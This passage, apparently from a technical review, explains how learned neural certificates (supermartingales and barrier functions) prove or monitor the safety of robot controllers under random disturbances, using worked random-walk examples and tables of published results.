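A reach-avoid certificate also doesn't cover what happens after the robot arrives, and a disturbance may push it out of the target again. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) extends the condition of expected decrease into part of the target region. Each time the robot settles deep inside the region, its chance of ever leaving again is at most some q below 1. The chance of leaving N times is at most qᴺ, which is 0.5% for q = 0.9 and N = 50. Because this bound approaches zero as N grows, the robot eventually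 stays in the target for good with probability 1.

### A random walk towards danger

Safety alone needs no target, and ε can be zero. Suppose that at each time step a pedestrian and a robot end up one pace closer together with chance 0.3 and one pace further apart with chance 0.7. They collide if they ever get five paces closer than they were at the start. Let x be the net number of paces by which they have closed in, and let

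V(x) = (7/3)ˣ.

The expected next value is

0.3·(7/3)ˣ⁺¹ + 0.7·(7/3)ˣ⁻¹ = (7/3)ˣ·(0.7 + 0.3) = V(x).

V is therefore constant on average. It is never negative, starts at 1 and equals about 69.2 at five paces. The chance of ever reaching five paces is therefore at most 1/69.2, or about 1.4%, and for this walk the bound is exact.

Other choices of V give weaker results or none. With 2ˣ, the expected next value is 0.95 times the present one, so the certificate is valid, but V reaches only 32 at five paces and the bound is no better than 3.1%. With 3ˣ, the expected value rises by 13% per step, so the certificate is invalid. A learner has to make the same compromise, because V should rise steeply towards danger but must not rise on average along the robot's path. If steps in both directions are equally likely, no base above 1 works and the method gives no bound. This agrees with the Brownian example,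 in which the margin eventually reaches zero.

### Checking the conditions on a grid

The policy and certificate networks of Žikelić and colleagues each have two hidden layers of 128 neurons, far more neurons than the networks in Fossil's tests. The verifier lays a grid over the state space and uses interval bounds on each cell to check the conditions for starting and unsafe states. The form of the certificate network's output layer guarantees V ≥ 0.

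Expected decrease is harder to check, because it involves the policy, the dynamics, the certificate and an average over disturbances. The verifier tests it only at grid points but demands an extra margin there. The margin comes from *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Let the constants of the dynamics, the policy and the certificate be L_f, L_π and L_V, and let every state lie within a distance τ of some grid point. Moving from the grid point to that state has these effects:

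- V at the present state changes by at most L_V·τ.
- The action changes by at most L_π·τ.
- The next state therefore changes by at most L_f·(1 + L_π)·τ, and V there by at most L_V times that.

These changes add up to at most τK, where K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1). If the expected value of V falls by more than τK at every grid point, it also falls at every state in between.

With L_f = L_π = 1 and L_V = 2, K is 6. On a grid with τ = 0.01, V has to fall by more than 0.06 on average at each point. A point where V falls by 0.05 on average fails, although the certificate may be valid there. Halving τ lowers the required fall to 0.03, so the point passes. But the grid then has four times as many points in two dimensions and eight times as many in three.

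The verifier must also compute a rigorous upper bound on the average of V over disturbances. It divides the possible disturbances into intervals, finds the largest value V can take after a disturbance from each interval, and sums these values weighted by the intervals' probabilities.

### Training towards a proof

Training starts with a policy from ordinary reinforcement learning, which earns a reward in the target and a penalty in unsafe states. The learner then trains both networks with four kinds of loss. For p = 90% they are:

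- the largest excess of V over 1 among sampled starting states,
- the largest shortfall of V below 10 among sampled unsafe states,
- the average amount by which V fails to fall by τK, using randomly drawn disturbances,
- a penalty on Lipschitz constants above a set threshold.

The last term favours networks that the verifier can check on a coarser grid, which is unrelated to how safe the robot is. After each failed check, the learner retrains both networks using the counterexamples, and the verifier refines the grid. If no check has succeeded after three hours, the algorithm returns "unknown".

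Žikelić and colleagues tested it on a simple system with two state variables, on balancing a pendulum, and on steering past two obstacles to a target. They compared it with an earlier method that certifies only that the robot reaches the target, and calculated afterwards what safety its certificate happened to imply. In a second test, they started from poor policies that had received only a fifth of the usual preliminary training. These are the highest probabilities they certified:

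| Task | Standard start | Earlier method | Poor policy, unchanged | Poor policy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable system | 93.3% | 83.4% | failed | 96.7% |
| Pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% | failed | failed |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | failed | failed | 80.9% |

The algorithm repaired two of the three poor policies, but only when it could use the counterexamples to change the policy as well as the certificate. The pendulum result shows that the algorithm needs a reasonable initial policy. The percentages are lower bounds on the true probability of success, so a policy certified at 90.4% may succeed much more often.

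In the collision-avoidance task, the unsafe region is fixed and the state has only two variables, so the obstacles do not move. Including a pedestrian would add state variables, and the proof would have to model the pedestrian's unpredictable movements as a disturbance with a known distribution.

### Logarithmic certificates

A failure rate of one in ten is far too high around people, but the check soon becomes impractical as p increases. V must be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe region. For p = 99.9999%, the second bound is one million. If the two regions are 1 unit apart, L_V is then at least 999,999, and the grid has to be correspondingly fine.

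Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate instead. The conditions become V ≤ 0 at the start, V ≥ ln(1/(1 − p)) in unsafe states, and

ln E[exp(V(next state))] ≤ V(present state) − ε.

If V meets these conditions, exp(V) is an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale, so the guarantee is the same. For 99.9999%, V has to rise by only 13.8. Using the logarithm helps in the random walk, for example, because the certificate (7/3)ˣ rises by 1.3 over the first pace and by almost 40 over the fifth, while its logarithm rises by 0.85 at every pace.

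The grid check also becomes less demanding, because subtracting τK from the certificate's logarithm lowers the certificate itself by a percentage. Without the logarithm, the check has to subtract a fixed amount large enough for the certificate's steepest part. In an example with p = 99.99%, Badings and colleagues calculate that the grid can be more than 60 times coarser in each dimension, so a two-dimensional grid needs at least 3,600 times fewer points.

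Their second improvement is a better estimate of the Lipschitz constants. The simplest bound multiplies the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. This overestimates the constant when the neurons that one layer stretches most have little influence on the next. Badings and colleagues give those neurons less weight and also use the fact that a ReLU neuron outputs the average of its input and its input's absolute value. For a small example network, the simple bound is 10 and theirs is 4, the true constant.

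Their verifier also refines the grid only where this could help the candidate pass. If a condition fails at a grid point even without the extra margin, the candidate is invalid however fine the grid, so the verifier sends the counterexamples to the learner. Otherwise, it splits only the cells that failed.

The tests used seven probability levels from 80% to 99.9999% for tasks with two state variables, and five of those levels for tasks with three. A level counted as reached if at least eight of ten runs produced a proof within half an hour.

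| Task | State variables | Ordinary certificate | Logarithmic certificate, better constants | Average time at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable system | 2 | 99.9% | 99.9999% | 42 s |
| The same, harder layout | 2 | none | 99.9999% | 175 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 80% | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 80% | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | none at 90% or above | 99.9999% | 454 s |
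| Planar robot | 3 | none | 99.99% | 400 s |

For the tasks with two state variables, raising the required probability from 80% to 99.9999% at most doubled the running time, so the main obstacle is now the number of state variables rather than high probabilities. In a preliminary test with four variables, only five of ten runs reached 99.99% within 90 minutes. The method also worked with starting policies from four other reinforcement learning algorithms, but no single group of training settings suited every task.

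A certificate that a policy's failure probability is at most one in a million depends on the rarest disturbances. The proof uses the model's probabilities for these disturbances, but recordings of people provide the least information about them.

### Continuous time

In February 2026, Kong and colleagues certified systems that move continuously under random noise. The first three conditions are the same as before, with a threshold β in place of 1/(1 − p), and the certified probability is 1 − 1/β. The expected *rate* of change of V must be negative outside the target and the unsafe region, which replaces the expected decrease per step. This rate includes the second derivatives of V, because noise raises the average of a function that curves upwards. Kong and colleagues use smooth networks because ReLU networks have no usable second derivative at their kinks.

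Another method combines the learner with the verifier. It divides the state space into cells and uses interval bounds to calculate the worst possible violation of each condition in each cell. The loss is the sum of these violations, so training that reaches zero loss proves that every condition holds in every cell. During training, the algorithm splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin. The loss for the expected rate of change also depends on the policy, so the same training can adjust both networks.

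An earlier continuous-time method, which checks the network after training, ran out of memory on a system with three variables. Kong and colleagues certified 95% for systems with up to five variables, although the largest took almost 32 hours and 342,208 cells. They also trained policies together with certificates for four systems, each at 95%. One of these, which took almost 23 hours, was a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15 aircraft, which has to change from near-hovering to forward flight. All four policies succeeded in every simulation.

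Five variables are too few to describe even a robot and one pedestrian in an open hall. That takes six: two for their relative position and two for each one's velocity.

For larger systems, Kong and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee based on random samples. They fix all but the last layer of a trained network, then choose that layer so that the conditions hold at up to a million sampled states. For a problem with ten state variables, this meant solving a linear program, which took about a minute and a half. If the samples are drawn uniformly, the conditions hold in all but at most 0.013% of the state space, with 99.9999999% confidence.

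In that test, the method estimated a success probability above 99.999%, but this estimate is valid only if the conditions also hold in the remaining 0.013% of the volume. The robot could still enter that small region often, for example if it is a doorway that every run passes through.

### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning already trains a network that predicts how well a run will go. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, published in May, prove that with a suitable reward this prediction contains a certificate. Let J(x) be the expected total reward from state x, with later rewards discounted by γ per step, and define

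W(x) = 1/(1 − γ) − J(x).

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 at every step once it has reached its goal and will stay there, and 0 before that. With γ = 0.9, J is 10 at the goal, 9 one step away, 8.1 two steps away and 7.29 three steps away. W is therefore 0, 1, 1.9 and 2.71, so it falls as the robot approaches. With random disturbances, W still falls on average, because after each step the future reward is discounted by one fewer factor of γ.

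The theorem covers many tasks besides reaching a goal. A small automaton tracks the robot's progress, for example whether the robot has entered a forbidden cell, and the reward depends on the automaton's state. The first of two reward designs requires knowing which states the policy can never leave after reaching them. The second needs only the task description, but it penalises steps on which the task is still open and applies the discount only in states with a reward or penalty. Both designs require a limit on how long the policy takes on average.

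Abate and colleagues tested the designs on a 20-by-20 grid, where a robot moves in the intended direction two thirds of the time and slips sideways otherwise. For each of eight tasks, they tested one policy that succeeds with probability 1 and one that does not. Every policy of the first kind yielded a valid certificate, and none of the others did, including one that succeeded 83% of the time.

The theorem applies only to policies that succeed with probability 1, so it can't certify one that is 99.99% safe, and a robot among unpredictable people may have no policy that does better. The grid was small enough to calculate J exactly, but in a continuous state space a neural network would have to approximate J, and a verifier would again have to check the candidate W.

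## Certificates when behaviour differs from the model

A certificate proves a property of a model, which contains the dynamics, the policy and a probability distribution for the disturbances. If a disturbance represents a person's behaviour, the proof covers only people who behave as that distribution describes. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model is fixed at design time, so a change in the surroundings can invalidate the guarantee after deployment.

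In the random walk from the previous section, the robot and the pedestrian end up one pace closer with chance 0.3 at each step. The certificate V(x) = (7/3)ˣ limits the risk of ever closing by five paces to 1.4%. Suppose the true chance is 0.4. The expected next value is then

0.4·(7/3)ˣ⁺¹ + 0.6·(7/3)ˣ⁻¹ ≈ 1.19·(7/3)ˣ,

so V rises by 19% per step on average instead of staying constant. The true risk is (0.4/0.6)⁵, or 13.2%, about nine times the certified limit.

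A model can also be wrong even if it has the right frequency of approaching steps. The walk draws each step independently. Suppose instead that each pedestrian decides once, at the start, with 30% approaching until they reach the robot and 70% moving away. Recordings of many pedestrians would still show 30% of steps approaching, but 30% of encounters would end in a collision. Pedestrians who respond to the robot's policy can cause either kind of error.

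### Certifying a family of models

Engineers who do not know the exact probability can use a proof that covers a range of probabilities. Suppose the chance q of a step closer is at most 0.4. The function V(x) = 1.5ˣ never rises on average for any such q, and it reaches 7.6 at five paces, so the risk is at most 13.2% for the whole range. This bound is much looser than necessary for a pedestrian with q = 0.3, but it still holds if q changes at every step, provided q never exceeds 0.4.

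*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) gives a general method for such families. The method adds the unknown parameters to the state as variables that stay constant during a run. The existing supermartingale theorems then apply to the enlarged state, and both the certificate and the policy may depend on the parameters.

For the walk, V(x, q) = ((1 − q)/q)ˣ is a certificate of this kind, but it relies on q staying fixed. If q falls from 0.4 to 0.3 after the pedestrian has come four paces closer, V jumps from 5.1 to 29.6, even though the pedestrian is now less likely to approach. The theorem therefore does not cover people who change their behaviour during an encounter, unless the certificate is independent of q. A policy that depends on q also has a practical problem, because the robot would have to know q for each pedestrian it meets.

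The algorithm writes the certificate and the policy as polynomials with unknown coefficients and uses an SMT solver to search for coefficients that satisfy all the conditions. To find which parameter values are acceptable, it starts with one box containing all the parameter values. It tries to prove that the requirement can be met throughout the box, and then that it cannot be met anywhere in the box. If both fail, it splits the box along its longest side and repeats the process on each half.

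Mallik and Žikelić tested this on a one-dimensional random walk with one parameter that shifts each step and another that scales the noise. The walk starts between 2 and 3 and must reach 90 with at least 90% probability. In two of three variants, the faster of two solvers classified at least 87.5% of the parameter region within three minutes. In the third, it classified 85% but did not reach 87.5% within the 15-minute limit. Some of the certified cases are easy. In one example region, the chosen action moves the walk forward by at least 0.1 per step regardless of the noise.

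The algorithm shows that a parameter value is unacceptable by proving that, under every policy, the walk has at least a 10% chance of never reaching the target. This was the only safety property in the tests, and a 10% guarantee would be useless for a robot. But if engineers fixed the robot's policy and treated an unpredictable actor's movements as the actions, the same kind of proof could cover everything that actor is allowed to do. Mallik and Žikelić did not test this. Finding the robot's policy at the same time would be a game between two decision-makers, which their model does not include.

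### Reusing a proof after a local change

Sometimes engineers know where behaviour has changed but not how. In *VeRecycle*, Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025) calculate how much of an old guarantee survives. Let ρ be the certified probability of reaching the target safely, and let m be the lowest value of the certificate anywhere in the changed region. If m is at least 1, the guarantee that remains is

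min(ρ, 1 − 1/m).

The formula treats the whole changed region as unsafe. Behaviour outside the region is unchanged so, by the original argument, the chance of ever entering it is still at most 1/m. This bound holds whatever happens inside the region. Lutz and colleagues prove that the same certificate can't guarantee a higher probability of safety without further assumptions about the new behaviour.

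Suppose the pedestrian in the random walk follows the model until they are three paces closer than at the start, then behaves unpredictably. V is 12.7 at that point, so the chance of the pedestrian getting that close is at most 7.9%. The robot therefore avoids a collision with probability at least 92.1%, compared with 98.6% if the pedestrian always follows the model. If the pedestrian is unpredictable from the start, where V is 1, the certificate gives no guarantee.

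The tests used a simulated warehouse with nine rooms, in which a separate certified policy takes the robot from one room to the next. Conditions then change in one room, for example when a spill makes the floor slippery. VeRecycle bounds m with interval arithmetic, updates each policy's guarantee, and searches for the route with the highest product of guarantees. In one example, the guarantee for the original route fell to zero, but another route still had a guarantee of at least 33%.

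With VeRecycle, the best route kept an average guarantee of 38% across seven possible locations of the change. Training new certificates from scratch gave 20%, and retraining from the old ones gave 42%. VeRecycle needed about a thousandth of the computing time of a fresh certification. It did worst when the change was next to the target room, keeping a guarantee of 24%, compared with 40% for retraining from the old certificates.

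The method works better for a wet floor than for a change in people's habits, because a spill affects only one place. Pedestrians who learn that the robot always yields may behave differently at every distance from it, including at the start of an encounter.

### Checking a barrier a few seconds ahead

Another response is to check the certificate while the robot operates. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, verify only the part of a neural barrier that the system could reach soon. At each step their monitor does the following:

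1. It calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time, given limits on its control inputs.
2. If the region contains no unsafe state, it waits for the next observation.
3. Otherwise, it searches between the present state and an unsafe one for a point on the barrier's border, where B = 0.
4. It checks the barrier condition around that point and along the neighbouring parts of the border, and triggers a fail-safe manoeuvre if the condition fails.

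The fourth step is fast because a ReLU network is linear within each region where the same neurons are active. Checking one such region only requires solving a set of linear inequalities.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another satellite, with six state variables. For a barrier with eight layers of 16 neurons, full verification had not finished after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, and the controller acted every 100 milliseconds. The monitor found a violation in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 of them when it looked 20 seconds ahead. The satellite would not necessarily have become unsafe in those runs, since the violation may have been at a state it could have reached but would not have.

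This monitor can give a warning before harm occurs, but only about a flaw in the certificate. It predicts the reachable states with the same kind of model as the original proof. Around a pedestrian, this prediction would depend on an assumed limit on the person's speed, so the monitor may give no warning if the person moves faster. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a warning can also come too late if the system is already close to the barrier's border.

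### Detecting a wrong model from observed steps

Detecting that the model itself is wrong requires data from operation. A single step is not enough, because V can rise by chance even when the model is right. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore accumulate evidence with a method based on betting. Their monitor keeps a number M that starts at 1. It converts each change in V into a score W, which is never below −1 and averages at most zero if the certificate's condition holds. It then multiplies M by

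1 + λW,

where λ is a stake between 0 and 1, chosen before the step. If the condition holds, M is itself a supermartingale, and the gambler's argument from the previous section limits its chance of ever reaching 20 to 5%. An alarm at M = 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of being false, however long the monitor runs.

In the random walk, a step closer can score 7/3 and a step apart −1. The average score is then zero if the chance of a step closer is 0.3, and 1/3 if it is 0.4. When the chance is 0.4, M grows fastest with a stake of 1/7, which multiplies M by 4/3 for each step closer and by 6/7 for each step apart. Even with this stake, M typically takes more than 100 steps to reach 20. It grows faster in walks that end in a collision, but about three quarters of those collisions happen within 31 steps, before M can reach 20. If the monitor carries M over from one pedestrian to the next,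 the alarm mainly protects pedestrians the robot meets later.

A real monitor doesn't know the best stake, so it estimates one from earlier scores. Giacobbe and colleagues compared giving all earlier scores equal weight with giving more weight to recent scores or to those from nearby states. The table shows results for some of the systems they altered, with 50 runs each:

| Change to the system | Share of steps that broke the condition | Runs detected, equal weights | Runs detected, nearby states | Median delay, nearby states |
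|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building loses 8% of its heating | 25% | 0 | 50 | 3,043 steps |
| Building loses 12% of its heating | 38% | 0 | 50 | 732 steps |
| Water tanks with more frequent bursts | 11% | 0 | 34 | 28,507 steps |
| Controller 5% too weak | 100% | 19 | 16 | fewer than half detected |
| Controller 20% too weak | 100% | 50 | 50 | 2,264 steps |

Giving more weight to nearby states helps when the model is wrong in only part of the state space, because with equal weights a good fit elsewhere hides the error. This matters for robots among people, since a pedestrian model may be accurate at a distance and wrong at close range.

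The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the certificate's condition holds. In the row for the slightly weakened controller, the condition failed at every step, but the monitors missed it in most runs because the effect was small compared with the noise. An alarm indicates that the proof no longer applies, but the robot may still be safe.

### Returning violations to the learner

Monitoring data can also help repair a policy. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) replace the verifier in the learning loop with a monitor. Their method is for systems that engineers can run but whose dynamics are unknown. The monitor records every visited state where the system is unsafe or a barrier condition fails, and estimates the barrier's rate of change from two successive observations. The learner then retrains the policy and the barrier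 on the recorded states, with the usual penalties for violating the conditions.

Recording broken barrier conditions as well as collisions gives the learner earlier evidence. A drone heading for an obstacle at high speed may break the barrier condition well before it hits anything, when a different action would still help. A second version of the monitor estimates how soon a violation could occur if the drone accelerated as hard as it can.

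Yu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated delivery drone that flies among 1,024 others and observes the eight nearest. They recorded violations in 1,000 runs and then tested the retrained policy in 50 more:

| Training data added | Time in safe states | Time when the barrier condition held |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.99% | 45.38% |
| Unsafe states only | 96.61% | not measured |
| Unsafe states and broken barrier conditions | 99.13% | 90.66% |

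The third policy was safer than the second, although its monitor collected fewer states (548 compared with 878). It still spent almost 1% of its time in unsafe states, or about one second in a two-minute flight. The barrier condition also failed about 9% of the time, so the repaired barrier was not a valid certificate even along the tested paths.

The loop stops when the monitor finds no more violations, but it can find them only in states the system visits. Yu and colleagues state that the repaired policy has no guarantee and could in principle be worse than the original. They recommend starting with a policy that is already safe at least 90% of the time. Near people, collecting the data would involve real violations, and the repaired policy might change how people behave. To regain a proof, engineers would have to update the model with the new observations and run the verifier again.

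### How the cost of a proof grows

The number of grid cells grows quickly with every state variable, even if the verifier refines the grid only where necessary. Kong and colleagues certified versions of the same noisy system with two to five variables, each at 95%:

| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

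The last step multiplied the number of cells by 5.6. If every further variable did the same, the six variables for a robot and one pedestrian in an open hall would need about 1.9 million cells. A second pedestrian would add four variables, for position and velocity, and raise the number to almost 2 billion.

The certified examples from these learner–verifier methods contain no people. The closest to a second agent is the satellite that Henzinger and colleagues' spacecraft approaches, but it follows its orbit and does not react. The model also has no random disturbances. A full check of the barrier took 50 seconds for a small network, even with six variables. Yu and colleagues' drone flies among many others, but it is the only one with a learned policy. The others follow fixed routes, and the result has no proof. A limited literature search found no learner–verifier proof for several independently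 acting agents or for an adversarial opponent, though such work may exist. Yu and colleagues name multi-agent systems as a topic for future research.

Dividing the task can reduce the work of certification. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) do this in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, using the nine-room environment later used to test VeRecycle. Their algorithm could not certify a single policy for the whole route, so it trained a separate policy and certificate for each move between rooms, with each move ending in the region where the next begins. It then found a complete route made up of certified moves.

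The guarantees in this approach multiply, so two successive moves with guarantees of 72.3% and 72.2% have a combined guarantee of only 52%. Žikelić and colleagues reduce this loss with a tighter bound for each move, based on the minimum number of steps the robot needs to reach danger. If V falls by at least 1% per step on average and danger is about 200 steps away, the tighter bound raises a 99% guarantee to 99.87%.

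Dividing a route into rooms does not reduce the number of variables needed for people, because each pedestrian in a room still has a position and velocity. Engineers could instead certify the robot with each pedestrian separately, but the robot has one policy for everyone around it and may swerve towards one pedestrian to avoid another. A proof for the robot alone with the first pedestrian does not cover that manoeuvre.

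Sampling avoids the grid but leaves a small part of the state space where the conditions may fail. In Kong and colleagues' sampling method, the number of states to check depends on the desired accuracy and the number of adjustable weights in the network's last layer, but not on the number of state variables. Making the limit on the part where the conditions may fail ten times smaller takes about ten times as many samples and ten times as long. Sampling more states doesn't correct a wrong model of a person, because the method uses the model's equations to test the conditions at every sampled state.
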